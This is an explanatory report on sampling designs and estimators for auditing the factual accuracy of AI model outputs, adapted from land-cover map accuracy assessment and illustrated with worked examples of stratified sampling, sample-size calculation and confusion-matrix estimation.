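# Sampling designs for measuring how factually accurate AI model outputs are

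## How map makers measure accuracy, and how the method carries over to model outputs

An accuracy audit of an AI model estimates what share of a defined set of the model's outputs is factually correct, and how uncertain that estimate is. The set might be one month's answers from one product, or every summary a news service generated in a year. It is nearly always too large for people to check in full, so auditors check a sample and use it to estimate the accuracy of the whole set.

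Makers of land-cover maps have worked on the same problem for about fifty years. Their maps assign each small square of ground, or pixel, to a class such as forest, cropland or water, usually by running a classifier over satellite images. A national map can contain hundreds of millions of pixels. Some are mislabeled, and nobody can visit them all to check. The map makers' solution comes from survey statistics. Because it does not depend on a theory of how the classifier goes wrong, it can also be used for text.

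### Samples, estimates and their uncertainty

Suppose a company wants to know how accurate its assistant's two million answers from March were. Those answers are the target population. The sampling frame is the list the auditor draws from, in this case the server log. If the log omits conversations that users deleted, the answers in them still belong to the population but can't be drawn. An answer's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample. In a probability sample, the draw is random, every answer in the population has an inclusion probability above zero, and the auditor knows that probability for each answer drawn.

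*Design and Analysis for Thematic Map Accuracy Assessment* (Stehman and Czaplewski, 1998) explains why every unit needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. If some units have no chance, the result does not describe the whole map. Assessors have sometimes sampled only the interiors of uniform patches to avoid location errors at the edges, and their accuracy figures typically come out too high. If the chances are unknown, assessors cannot work out how much weight to give each checked unit. Samples from easily reached sites, or from places that already had aerial photographs, have this defect. They may describe the accessible ground well, but assessors cannot defensibly extend the result to the rest of the map. The equivalent for model outputs is a sample of answers that users complained about, or of answers to questions that already have an answer key.

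Auditors often divide the population into strata, non-overlapping groups that together cover everything, and sample each one separately. Suppose medical answers make up 5% of March's total. The auditor checks 500 medical answers and finds 350 correct, then checks 500 of the others and finds 450 correct. The combined sample is 80% correct, but half of it is medical answers, which overstates their share of the total. Weighting each stratum's accuracy by its share of March's answers gives an estimate of 89%.

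An estimator is the rule that turns checked outputs into a figure, and the figure is an estimate. The weighted rule is unbiased, meaning that the average of its estimates over all the samples the design could have produced equals the true share. The raw tally has a bias of about nine points here, and checking ten times as many answers in the same proportions would not change it. Even with an unbiased estimator, the estimate from a single audit can be far from the true share, as Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, the current protocol of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites.

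The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one possible sample to another. If the auditor draws 1,000 answers at random from the log and finds 820 correct, the estimate is 82% and the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 79.6% to 84.4%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Precision depends on how many units people check and hardly at all on what fraction of the population they make up, which Stehman (2020) notes in *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment* is commonly misunderstood. A sample of 1,000 answers therefore gives almost the same precision for a log of 200 million answers as for a log of two million.

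These methods use design-based inference, which treats the correctness of each output as fixed and the selection of the sample as the only source of randomness. The alternative, model-based inference, can work with nonrandom samples, but its conclusions hold only if the assumed statistical model of the errors is right. A design-based confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistaken fact checks or missing log entries.

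### From overall accuracy to a three-part procedure

Accuracy tables for crop maps appeared as early as 1970, according to *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products* (Stehman and Foody, 2019). Many early assessments had faults that persist today. Their makers left out standard errors, placed field transects non-randomly, or analysed stratified samples with formulas for unstratified ones.

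Interest in measuring map accuracy grew in the 1980s, when digital imagery and cheaper computing displaced maps that experts had drawn by eye and that people often accepted as correct. Assessors then mostly reported overall accuracy, the share of the mapped area with the right label. Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, shows the weakness of that figure with a region that is 98% stable forest and 2% forest loss. A map that labels every pixel "forest" has an overall accuracy of 98% but is useless for measuring forest loss.

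A second map of the region could make the opposite mistake, marking all the real loss correctly but also marking 2% of the stable forest as lost. Its overall accuracy would again be 98%, but it would show almost 4% of the region as lost, about double the true figure. Czaplewski (1992) warned map makers that a small error rate in a common class can badly inflate the apparent area of a rare one.

Assessors need a confusion matrix to tell the two maps apart. This table cross-tabulates the map's labels with reference labels, which are the best available judgments of what is on the ground. Assessors use it to compute two figures for each class. User's accuracy, called precision in machine learning, is the share of the area mapped as a class that belongs to that class. Producer's accuracy, or recall, is the share of the area belonging to a class that the map labels correctly. For forest loss, the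 all-forest map has a producer's accuracy of zero. The second map has a producer's accuracy of 100% but a user's accuracy of only about 50%.

The same problem arises with an automatic grader, a model that marks outputs as correct or incorrect. If 98% of a system's answers are right, a grader that passes everything is right 98% of the time and catches no errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a grader that accepts most answers can look accurate while separating correct from incorrect answers poorly.

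The key statistical method was introduced early but took decades to catch on. Card (1982), in *Using known map category marginal frequencies to improve estimates of thematic map accuracy*, weighted the sample results by the exact size of each map class, which anyone can find by counting the pixels on the finished map. This rule, now usually called the stratified estimator, came from William Cochran's work on sampling in the social sciences. Card gave map makers the equations and a numerical example, and showed that the estimates are the same whether the assessor samples the map as a whole or class by class.

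Card also saw that the area of a class should be estimated from the reference labels, not from the map's own count. The map's role is then to make that estimate more precise, so even a poor map can support a sound figure for forest loss. According to Olofsson, applied work largely ignored bias and uncertainty until at least 2010.

Stehman and Czaplewski separated accuracy assessment into three components, which gave the field its working structure. The sampling design sets how to choose the units to check. The response design sets how to decide each chosen unit's reference label, including what evidence the interpreter may use and what counts as agreement with the map. The analysis turns the results into estimates, using formulas that account for each unit's probability of being included in the sample. Separating the components is useful because a strong one can't make up for a weak one.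 Expert fact checks of a haphazard sample describe only that sample, and even a perfectly random sample reveals little about accuracy if the checkers are guessing.

This became a standard in 2014, when Olofsson, Foody and colleagues published *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*. They asked map makers to draw a probability sample, obtain reference labels considerably more accurate than the map, report confidence intervals, examine errors in the reference labels, and document every departure from good practice. The 2025 protocol also tells map producers to set aside at least 30% of the total budget for the accuracy assessment, and describes a map without one as an untested hypothesis.

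### Scores that are not map accuracy

Most land-cover maps are now made with machine learning, which has brought in a confusion familiar from AI benchmarks. Developers set aside part of their labelled data, test the classifier on it and report the score as the accuracy of the map. Tyukavina and colleagues reject this because the score measures how well the classifier generalises to similar data, and the set-aside data are rarely a probability sample of the map. Even when they are, their errors tend to match those in the training data, which inflates the score. In *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) add two more things that people mistake for validation, the classifier's own confidence scores and agreement with another map.

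The makers of WorldCereal, a global cropland map, drew 50,000 sites at random before they produced the map, and several experts interpreted each site. The resulting figures estimate the accuracy of the map itself. The makers of a global map of canopy height tested theirs against held-out measurements from a spaceborne laser that takes no readings north of 51.6 degrees. Every forest north of that line had an inclusion probability of zero, so the test does not measure the map's accuracy there.

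The counterparts for a language model are a benchmark score, the model's stated confidence, and its agreement with a second model. Each can be informative, but none is an estimate of how accurate the product's answers to its users were in a given month.

### What corresponds to what

| In map assessment | In an audit of model outputs |
|---|---|
| Mapped region | Target population, such as one month's answers |
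| Pixel | Output, or a single claim within it |
| Map class | Automatic label, such as a grader's verdict |
| Ground check | Fact check |
| Area of a class | Share of outputs |

The last row is easy to misread. Once a grader has marked every output, its verdicts serve as the map, and "correct" is one of the map's classes. The factual accuracy of the outputs then corresponds to the area of that class, while the accuracy of the map corresponds to how often the grader is right. An auditor who reports the share of outputs that the grader passed as the share that is true is doing what map makers call pixel counting. Sialelli and colleagues explain that land-cover specialists gave it up because the total for a class is wrong unless the pixels wrongly added to it equal those wrongly left out, and counting more pixels does not remove the error.

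Researchers have applied parts of this method to model outputs, and Choi and colleagues come closest to its sampling design. They fix a population of answers to a multiple-choice exam, sort the answers into strata by the model's reported confidence, and apply the stratified estimator. The reported confidence need not be reliable, because it only sorts the answers, just as a flawed map can still define useful strata. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5, the method estimated the model's true score of 80.54% with a bias near zero. The exam came with an answer key, so they did not face the hard part of a response design, which is deciding whether free text is true.

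Two further studies use parts of the map procedure, though not to measure factual accuracy. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) forms strata from a language model's predicted essay scores before any human scores the essays, so the predictions play the role of map classes. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) follows the procedure more closely. An automated pipeline labelled 19,405 research records by topic, industry and kind of data. Human auditors then checked 1,000 of them under a blinding protocol, with each checked record representing about 19 in the corpus, and the results were used to correct the pipeline's counts. Applying the whole procedure to the truth of generated text is still an extrapolation from such partial uses, though there is no statistical reason to expect it to fail.

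### Where the correspondence strains

A finished map is fixed, while a language model can answer the same question differently on each run, for each user and after each update. Design-based inference deals with this by treating a fixed set of recorded outputs as the population. The March log contains the answer each user received, so the population already includes random variation and the mix of users. The audit cannot estimate accuracy for April. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a study of language models that flag illicit transactions, clearly separates sampling error from variation between runs. It computes a sampling error for five stored sets of predictions, reports the variation between the five runs separately, and applies the sampling result only to those stored predictions, not to future runs.

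Maps also change more often than they used to. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical global sampling methods for estimating area and map accuracy of land cover and change*, observe that a team can now produce several versions of a global map within days, each in need of validation. The ground stays the same when the map changes, so map makers can use one set of reference labels to assess a second map, provided they adjust the formulas. Auditors of text mostly cannot do this, because a fact check applies only to the answer that was checked. When a new model version produces answers with different wording and claims, they have to redo much of the checking, except on questions with a fixed correct answer.

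Every pixel on a land-cover map already has a class label, so map makers can use the classes as strata. Text has no such labels, so an auditor has to create them from a grader's verdict, the model's confidence or the topic of the question. These strata help only if accuracy differs between them. A poor choice of strata makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the sample within each stratum is random and the weights are correct.

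Blinding is also harder with model outputs. Map interpreters can label a patch of ground without knowing what the map shows there, but a fact checker has to read the answer being tested, including its confident tone. An audit can still hide the grader's verdict from the checker.

Map makers never agreed on a unit of assessment, and the unit isn't settled for text either. Stehman and Czaplewski list assessments that used single points, pixels, blocks of pixels and plots of 400 hectares, and they insist mainly that assessors state which unit they chose. For text, the choice can greatly change the reported accuracy. If every answer in a log contains ten claims and exactly one of them is false, 90% of the claims are correct but every answer contains an error.

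## Choosing which outputs to check, and how many

The first step in designing a sample is to decide which outputs the accuracy figure will describe. For the assistant's March answers, the target population might be every answer the consumer app gave in English or Spanish from 1 to 31 March, from one named version of the model, with each delivered answer counted once. If any part of the definition is vague, it is unclear what the result describes. For example, if the company replaced the model on 15 March, an audit of the whole month would measure the accuracy of the answers users received, but not the accuracy of either version.

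An audit's accuracy figure depends on whether it counts every delivered answer or each distinct question once. Suppose common questions make up 60% of the traffic but only 5% of the distinct questions, and the model gets 98% of them right, against 80% of the rarer ones. Counting every delivered answer gives an accuracy of about 91%, which is the figure a regulator needs when asking how often users receive wrong answers. Counting each distinct question once gives about 81%, which is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much of the range of questions the model can handle.

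Many outputs, such as poems and small talk, contain nothing to check. The auditor can restrict the population to answers with at least one factual claim, but someone has to read the answers to identify them. Auditors therefore usually draw from the whole log and set aside answers without a claim. If 40% of answers contain a claim, the auditor draws 2,500 to get about 1,000 for checking. Being hard to verify is not a reason to set an answer aside, because such answers belong to the population and may well contain more errors than most.

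Results from a test set built to be difficult apply only to similarly difficult cases, even when the material comes from real use. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI reports how the model handled conversations modelled on challenging cases from its traffic, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. (Those tests concern disallowed content, not factual accuracy.) In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about Maine, where farmland covers about 3% of the state. They kept only image patches that were at least 10% cultivated, which raised the farmland share of their data to about 22%. That gave them enough farmland to test a classifier, but they state that neither the 22% nor the overall accuracy on these patches is an estimate for Maine. They also had people interpret 385 random points, but all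 the points lay within one block chosen for its high share of farmland, so they support conclusions only about that block.

### The frame and what it leaves out

The sampling frame for an audit of a public product is usually a company log, which leaves out some users and messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated dataset on how people use ChatGPT, omits enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI cautions that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. An accuracy audit that drew on the same messages would have the same gaps. In its notes on an earlier release, OpenAI also lists as excluded users who opted out of sharing messages for model training, users who gave an age under 18, and deleted content. An earlier OpenAI study of ChatGPT use also left out people who were not logged in, according to United Nations University's *What over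 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

Weighting can correct a log in which some messages were more likely to be sampled than others, but it cannot correct for a group of users who are missing altogether. OpenAI changed its logging infrastructure over the period, so messages from some days were more likely to enter the sample than messages from others. The company knew how many messages users had sent each day, so it could weight the sampled messages to restore each day's true share. No weight exceeded 1.5.

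An auditor can still calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. If the frame holds 90% of March's answers and 95% of those are correct, the accuracy of the full population lies between 85.5% and 95.5%, before allowing for sampling error. The auditor can instead narrow the population to what the frame covers and say so, which Tyukavina and colleagues allow but call less satisfactory. Olofsson and colleagues ask map makers to report the share of the region without usable reference imagery and the share of sampled units that nobody could assess. If that share is large, they write, only subjective judgment can determine how well the sample represents the map.

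The log includes refusals, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* treats as a third outcome beside accurate answers and errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. If an auditor removed refusals before sampling, the two models' accuracy figures would cover very different sets of questions. An auditor who keeps refusals in the sampling frame and records them separately can report both the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted answers that were correct.

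### Answers, claims and stages

Whether errors are counted by claim or by answer can affect which model looks more accurate. OpenAI measured factual errors on real ChatGPT traffic for the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results both ways. The model o3, which predates GPT-5, did slightly better than GPT-4o by claim (12.7% of claims were incorrect, against 12.9%) but slightly worse by answer (22.0% of answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6%). Both gaps are small enough that they might be sampling error. Length may also contribute, because o3's answers contained more correct claims on average (7.7, against 6.8 for GPT-4o), and a longer answer has more places for a major error.

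Whole answers are the natural unit to check when readers rely on the full text, as with a summary of a medical record. Checking individual claims shows how dense the errors are, but if every claim counts equally, an answer with twenty claims has twenty times the influence of an answer with one. The auditor has to judge and report accuracy in the same unit. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a common mistake in which assessors give a whole block of pixels one label, then report the agreement between blocks as the accuracy of a pixel map. An auditor who marks answers "mostly accurate" and reports the result as the share of true statements makes the same mistake.

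Two-stage sampling avoids the need to break all two million answers into a list of claims. The auditor draws a random sample of answers, lists the claims in those answers only, and checks all of the claims or a random few. When the population is what a model would produce from a set of prompts, the auditor draws a random sample of prompts, has the model answer each one several times, and checks a random selection of the outputs. Checking one output from each of 1,000 prompts usually gives a better estimate of overall accuracy than checking five from each of 200, though checking five helps to show how much the answers vary from run to run.

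A unit's inclusion probability is the product of its chances of selection at the two stages, and it can vary widely between units. Suppose an auditor draws one conversation in every 2,000 and checks one random answer from each. An answer in a conversation with two answers has a 1 in 4,000 chance of entering the sample, while an answer in a conversation with twenty has a 1 in 40,000 chance. Unless the auditor corrects for this, the results overrepresent short conversations. OpenAI's earlier study of ChatGPT use took one message from each sampled conversation. For the Signals data, OpenAI gave every message the same chance of selection, and it notes that this changed some of the reported shares.

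### What clustering costs

Claims from one answer form a cluster, and they tend to be right or wrong together. A model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the employer and the publications wrong. The intracluster correlation, r, measures this tendency. It is 0 when claims from the same answer are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 when every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. If the auditor checks m claims per answer, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect:

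design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With 10 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the design effect is 2.8. Checking 1,000 claims from 100 answers gives about as much information as checking 357 independent claims. An auditor who ignores the design effect will report a confidence interval about 40% too narrow.

Checking more claims from the same answers soon adds little information. However many claims an answer contains, it gives no more information than 1/r independent claims, which is five when r is 0.2. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European land cover study in which a 10 by 10 kilometre block gave no more information than 25 random points. They recommend clusters only when the savings are substantial or the assessment's purpose requires them.

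The second claim checked in a text answer can take less time than the first, because the checker has already read the answer and found sources on its subject. If this initial work takes c₁ minutes and each claim then takes c₂ minutes, a standard result from survey statistics gives the best number of claims per answer as the square root of (c₁/c₂) × (1 − r)/r, where r is the correlation in accuracy between claims from the same answer. With 10 minutes of initial work, 5 minutes per claim and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about three. Sixty hours of checking would then yield the equivalent of about 309 independent claims, compared with 240 at one claim per answer and 214 at ten.

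Near-duplicate questions should stay in the sample once it is drawn, even if they are correlated. Map makers sometimes move or drop sample points that lie close together. Tyukavina and colleagues warn against this because correlation between units doesn't bias a design-based estimate, whereas dropping units changes the inclusion probabilities, sometimes in ways nobody can work out. If thousands of users ask nearly the same question, those answers are part of what the product delivered.

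The auditor can pick answers independently at random or take every 2,000th answer from a random starting point. The second method spreads the sample evenly over the month and often gives a more precise estimate. However, there is no unbiased formula for its standard error, and the estimate could be off if errors followed a cycle that matched the spacing. Olofsson and colleagues generally prefer simple random selection, partly because assessors can enlarge or reduce the sample midway. If the answers are logged, the auditor can keep that flexibility by shuffling them all once and checking them in the shuffled order.

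### What can serve as strata

An auditor can stratify outputs by anything known about all of them before the draw. Choi and colleagues used the model's stated confidence. Other options include the topic, an automatic grader's flags and the stakes of the question, much as map makers stratify by region and class.

Dividing outputs into strata can make the overall accuracy estimate more precise if error rates differ between strata. It can also ensure enough checks to report accuracy separately for an important group, whatever that group's error rate. These two purposes can conflict. Stratifying by confidence or flags mostly improves precision, while stratifying by stakes mostly helps with separate reporting. Answers about drug doses may be no less accurate than answers about films, but an auditor would still want to know how accurate they are.

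Suppose a grader has flagged 10% of March's answers as doubtful, and that half of the flagged answers and 1% of the others are wrong. The overall error rate is then 5.9%. If the auditor ignores the flags and checks 1,000 answers at random, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points. If the auditor instead splits the 1,000 checks between the two groups in proportion to their size, the standard error falls to 0.58 points.

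Now suppose that the flags are worthless, so that both groups have an error rate of 5.9%. Proportional sampling again gives a standard error of 0.75 points, so the auditor loses no precision. If the auditor trusted the flags and used half of the checks on the flagged tenth, the standard error would rise to 0.95 points, but the estimate would still be unbiased. A poor stratifier therefore does harm only when the auditor uses it to oversample, and the harm is a wider interval.

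Map makers looking for missed forest loss sometimes put the pixels just outside the mapped loss into a separate stratum, called a buffer, because omissions tend to lie near boundaries. Similarly, if a grader gives numerical scores, answers that only just passed could form their own stratum, on the assumption that missed errors are more common there. The gain would depend on how well the scores track real errors.

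Using too many strata defeats the purpose of stratifying, because each one needs a minimum number of checks. Tyukavina and colleagues repeat a 1979 rule of thumb that each stratum needs at least 50 units, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points when accuracy is 90% and 7 when it is 60%. Ten topics, five languages and three confidence bands make 150 strata, which would require 7,500 checks. The usual solution is to merge small groups. An auditor can still estimate accuracy for a group that isn't its own stratum, but the number of checks in that group is then left to chance. Once the sample is drawn, the auditor weights answers by their original strata, even if a better grader later sorts them differently.

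### How many checks

For a simple random sample, the number of checks needed is

n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the distance from the estimate to either end of the confidence interval, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 checks. At 15 minutes each, they take about 456 hours. Because the formula divides by d squared, widening the margin to two points reduces the number of checks to 457, and narrowing it to half a point raises the number to about 7,300.

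The formula requires a guess at the error rate, which the audit is meant to measure. If the true rate is 10%, the 1,825 checks give a margin of 1.4 points instead of one. An auditor with no idea of the rate can use p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample size for any chosen margin (9,604 checks for a margin of one point). Tyukavina and colleagues advise treating all calculated sample sizes as guidelines and judging the finished audit by the standard errors it achieved.

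The 1,825 figure also assumes independent units. Multiplying it by the design effect of 2.8 gives 5,110 claims from 511 answers. Comparing two model versions takes more checks. The auditor needs about 3,650 per version to estimate the difference in error rates to within one percentage point, with separate samples and error rates near 5%.

The precision of a subgroup's figure depends on how many checks fall within that subgroup, so even a huge overall sample can include too few checks for some subgroups. OpenAI notes that its sample of 100,000 messages a month gives reliable global shares but more variable ones for individual US states. In an audit of that size, a group with 0.2% of the traffic would contribute 200 answers. If 5% of them were wrong, the confidence interval would extend three percentage points either way.

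A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for a rare error. If 0.1% of answers are dangerously wrong, the auditor probably wants to know whether the rate is closer to 0.08% or 0.12%, so precision has to be relative to the rate. In a mapping example from Tyukavina and colleagues, a standard error of one tenth of the estimated quantity takes 100 sample units for a class covering half the map and 3,233 for a class covering 3%. At the same relative precision, an error rate of 0.1% would take about 99,900.

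### When no errors turn up

If a sample contains no errors, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is known exactly. The correct calculation finds the highest error rate at which a clean sample would still be plausible. If the error rate is p, the chance that n independent checks find no errors is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 100 clean checks, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%.

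For 100 checks that find no errors, Tyukavina and colleagues give 2.3% as the upper end of a 95% interval for the error rate. But a product with a 2.3% error rate would still show no errors in 100 checks almost one time in ten, so for a 95% upper bound the auditor should use 3%.

Under this rule, very low error rates take many checks to demonstrate. To show that fewer than 1 answer in 100,000 contains a given kind of error, an auditor needs about 300,000 checks without finding one. If the auditor finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the number of checks needed rises to about 474,000. Stratification barely reduces these numbers. If a grader flags 1% of the answers as risky, the auditor can check those intensively, but still has to show that the other 99% are almost free of errors, which also takes close to 300,000 checks.

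### Dividing the checks among strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the checks as it has of the population, and equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the standard error of one chosen overall figure. It makes the checks in each stratum proportional to

W × √(p(1 − p))

where W is the stratum's share of the population and p is its error rate. The square root is largest when half the answers are wrong and shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 100%. Neyman allocation therefore favours strata that are large or unpredictable, which are not always those with the most errors.

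For the flagged and unflagged answers described above, 1,000 checks give the following standard errors, in percentage points.

| Allocation | Flagged / unflagged checks | Overall error rate | Error rate among flagged | Error rate among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 / 900 | 0.58 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| Equal | 500 / 500 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| Neyman | 358 / 642 | 0.44 | 2.6 | 0.39 |

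Each allocation is best for one of the three estimates. In *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling*, Stehman (2012) similarly found that, for maps of land change, Neyman allocation was preferable for estimating overall accuracy and the area of change, while equal allocation was effective for estimating user's accuracy. In this report's setting, user's accuracy is the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

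Producer's accuracy, the share of all wrong answers that the grader flagged, is harder to estimate because it depends on the errors the grader missed. Under proportional allocation, the auditor expects to find nine errors among the 900 unflagged answers, and each stands for 2,000 errors in the log. By chance the count could easily be five or fourteen, and the estimate would then be 91% or 78%. Rare map classes have the same problem. In *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026) mapped a class that covers less than 1% of the continent. Their map's overall accuracy was 99.6%, but its producer's accuracy for tree crops was 66%. They note that rarity makes omission estimates unstable, and they adjusted areas directly only in countries where tree crops covered more than 0.5% of the land.

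For maps with rare classes, Olofsson and colleagues suggest giving each rare class 50 to 100 checks and dividing the rest among the common classes in proportion to their area. In their hypothetical example, deforestation covers 2% of a map and the budget is 641 checks. Proportional allocation puts 13 checks in the deforestation class, and the standard error of its user's accuracy is 13.2 points. Equal allocation puts 160 there and lowers that standard error to 3.6 points, but it leaves fewer checks for the common classes, so the standard error of the deforested area rises from 3,600 to 4,035 hectares. Their compromise, with 75 checks in each of the two rare classes, gives standard errors of 5.3 points and 3,138 hectares. On the same assumptions, Neyman allocation for overall accuracy would give deforestation about 23 checks.

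The same compromise works for a small group of high-stakes answers. If questions about drug doses make up 0.5% of the log, a proportional sample of 1,000 contains about five of them. Raising that to 100 gives a usable estimate for dose answers and makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise, since 900 checks remain for everything else.

Neyman allocation requires error rates, which aren't known beforehand, so map makers often estimate them with a pilot sample. Tyukavina and colleagues give an example for forest loss in Nepal, with a pilot of 100 units in each of six strata. The pilot's standard error was about 21% of the estimated loss, and reducing it to the 10% target required a total of 1,366 units. The pilot found no loss in one stratum of stable forest, so the formula assigned that stratum no units, even though it covered 18% of the country. If the pilot had not already sampled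 it, part of the population would have had no chance of selection. They replaced the zero with a loss rate of 0.01%, which gave the stratum 22 units. Stable non-forest, where the pilot had found one case of loss in 100 units, received the largest allocation because it covered almost half of Nepal. It was assigned 571 units, compared with 73 for the stratum mapped as loss.

When an audit has several aims, Tyukavina and colleagues suggest working out the best allocation for each aim, then using the largest number for each stratum. If one aim calls for 100, 200 and 500 checks in three strata and another calls for 300, 150 and 700, the combined design uses 300, 200 and 700. If the budget covers only 600 checks, the auditor can halve each number or give up one of the aims, and should report which they did.

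## Turning checked outputs into an accuracy estimate

Once reviewers have checked the sampled outputs, the auditor can cross-tabulate the automatic labels with the reference labels. The counts in that table depend on how many checks the auditor gave each stratum, so they describe the sample and not the log. If the automatic labels served as the strata, the auditor converts each count into an estimated share of the population:

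pᵢⱼ = Wᵢ × nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of checked outputs with automatic label i and reference label j, nᵢ is the number of checked outputs in stratum i, and Wᵢ is that stratum's share of the population. The converted table has a row for each automatic label and a column for each reference label, and its cells add up to 1.

Overall accuracy is the sum of the cells where the two labels agree. The user's accuracy of a label is its agreeing cell divided by its row total, and the producer's accuracy is the same cell divided by its column total. The column total also estimates how common the label really is. Map makers use it to estimate the area of a class, and an auditor can use it to estimate the share of answers that are wrong.

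The standard error of a column total combines the uncertainty from all the strata:

standard error = √( Σ Wᵢ² eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1) )

Here Σ means a sum over the strata, and eᵢ is the share of stratum i's checks that have the reference label in question. The formula also gives the standard error of overall accuracy if eᵢ is the share of checks in which the two labels agree.

Tyukavina and colleagues ask map makers to publish the converted table, so that readers can merge classes or work out other measures for themselves.

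### Why the estimator is unbiased

Suppose a stratum contains four answers, one of which is wrong, and the auditor checks two at random. Three of the six equally likely pairs include the wrong answer and give an estimated error rate of 50%, and the other three give 0%. The average of the six estimates is 25%, which is the true error rate.

For a simple random sample of any size from any stratum, the average of nᵢⱼ / nᵢ over all possible draws equals the true share of stratum i that has reference label j. The auditor knows Wᵢ exactly from the log, so multiplying nᵢⱼ / nᵢ by Wᵢ gives an unbiased estimate of the cell's share of the population. Sums of these estimates are also unbiased. Producer's accuracy has a small bias because it divides one estimate by another, but this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

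### A worked example from forest mapping

The hypothetical deforestation map of Olofsson and colleagues has ten million pixels, or 900,000 hectares. Interpreters checked 640 of them, with these results:

| Mapped as | Deforestation | Forest gain | Stable forest | Stable non-forest | Checked | Share of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 | 2.0% |
| Forest gain | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 | 1.5% |
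| Stable forest | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 | 32.0% |
| Stable non-forest | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 | 64.5% |

The map shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation. To estimate the true area, the assessor converts the first column of counts into shares of the map. The 66 correct pixels become 0.020 × 66/75, or 1.76%. The one missed pixel in stable forest becomes 0.19%, and the two in stable non-forest become 0.40%. These add up to 2.35% of the map, or 21,158 hectares. The standard error is 0.35% of the map, which gives a 95% confidence interval of ± 6,158 hectares.

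Correcting the map's own count gives the same figure. Nine of the 75 checked deforestation pixels were false, so the assessor subtracts 2,160 hectares from the mapped 18,000, then adds 5,318 hectares for the deforestation the map missed. Some map makers therefore call the result an "error-adjusted" area. Tyukavina and colleagues discourage the term because it suggests the estimate starts from the map rather than the reference labels.

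The interval of 15,000 to about 27,300 hectares includes the mapped 18,000, so this sample does not prove that the map shows too little deforestation. The sample does provide an unbiased estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and a pixel count provides neither.

The weights matter even more for producer's accuracy. Interpreters found 69 deforested pixels, and the map had 66 of them right, for an unweighted producer's accuracy of 96%. The weighted figure is 75%, with an interval of ±21 percentage points, because the three missed pixels represent a much larger share of the deforested land than 3 in 69. Weighted overall accuracy is 95%, compared with 92% in the raw counts, but a reader given only that figure couldn't tell that the map misses about a quarter of the deforestation.

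### An audit of a million answers

Suppose an assistant gave 1,000,000 answers in a month and an automatic grader flagged 50,000 of them as probably wrong. Reviewers check 300 flagged answers and find 210 wrong, then check 700 unflagged answers and find 14 wrong. The sample contains 224 errors in 1,000 answers, a raw error rate of 22.4%. That rate is far too high as an estimate for the whole month, because flagged answers make up 30% of the sample but only 5% of all answers that month.

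Converting the counts gives these estimated shares of the month's answers:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Not flagged | 1.9% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Total | 5.4% | 94.6% | 100% |

The estimated error rate is the total of the first column, 5.4%. Its standard error is 0.52 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 5.4% ± 1.0 points.

Counting the flags alone would have given 5%, which is close only because the 15,000 correct answers that the grader flagged nearly offset the 19,000 wrong ones it missed. Olofsson warns map makers against relying on errors to cancel in this way. If the grader became stricter the following month, the flag count would rise even if the answers were no worse.

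The flag's user's accuracy is 70%, with an interval of about five points either way. Its producer's accuracy is 3.5 divided by 5.4, or about 65%, so the grader misses roughly a third of the wrong answers. The raw counts would have suggested 94% (210 of 224). Producer's accuracy has its own formula for the standard error:

standard error of P = √( (1 − P)² V₁ + P² V₂ ) / T

P is the producer's accuracy and T is the total share of wrong answers. V₁ and V₂ are the flagged and unflagged strata's contributions to the variance (squared standard error) of T. Here the formula gives a standard error of about six percentage points for P, so the interval runs from roughly 53% to 77%. A thousand checks therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the assistant's error rate but a rather imprecise one of the grader's ability to find errors.

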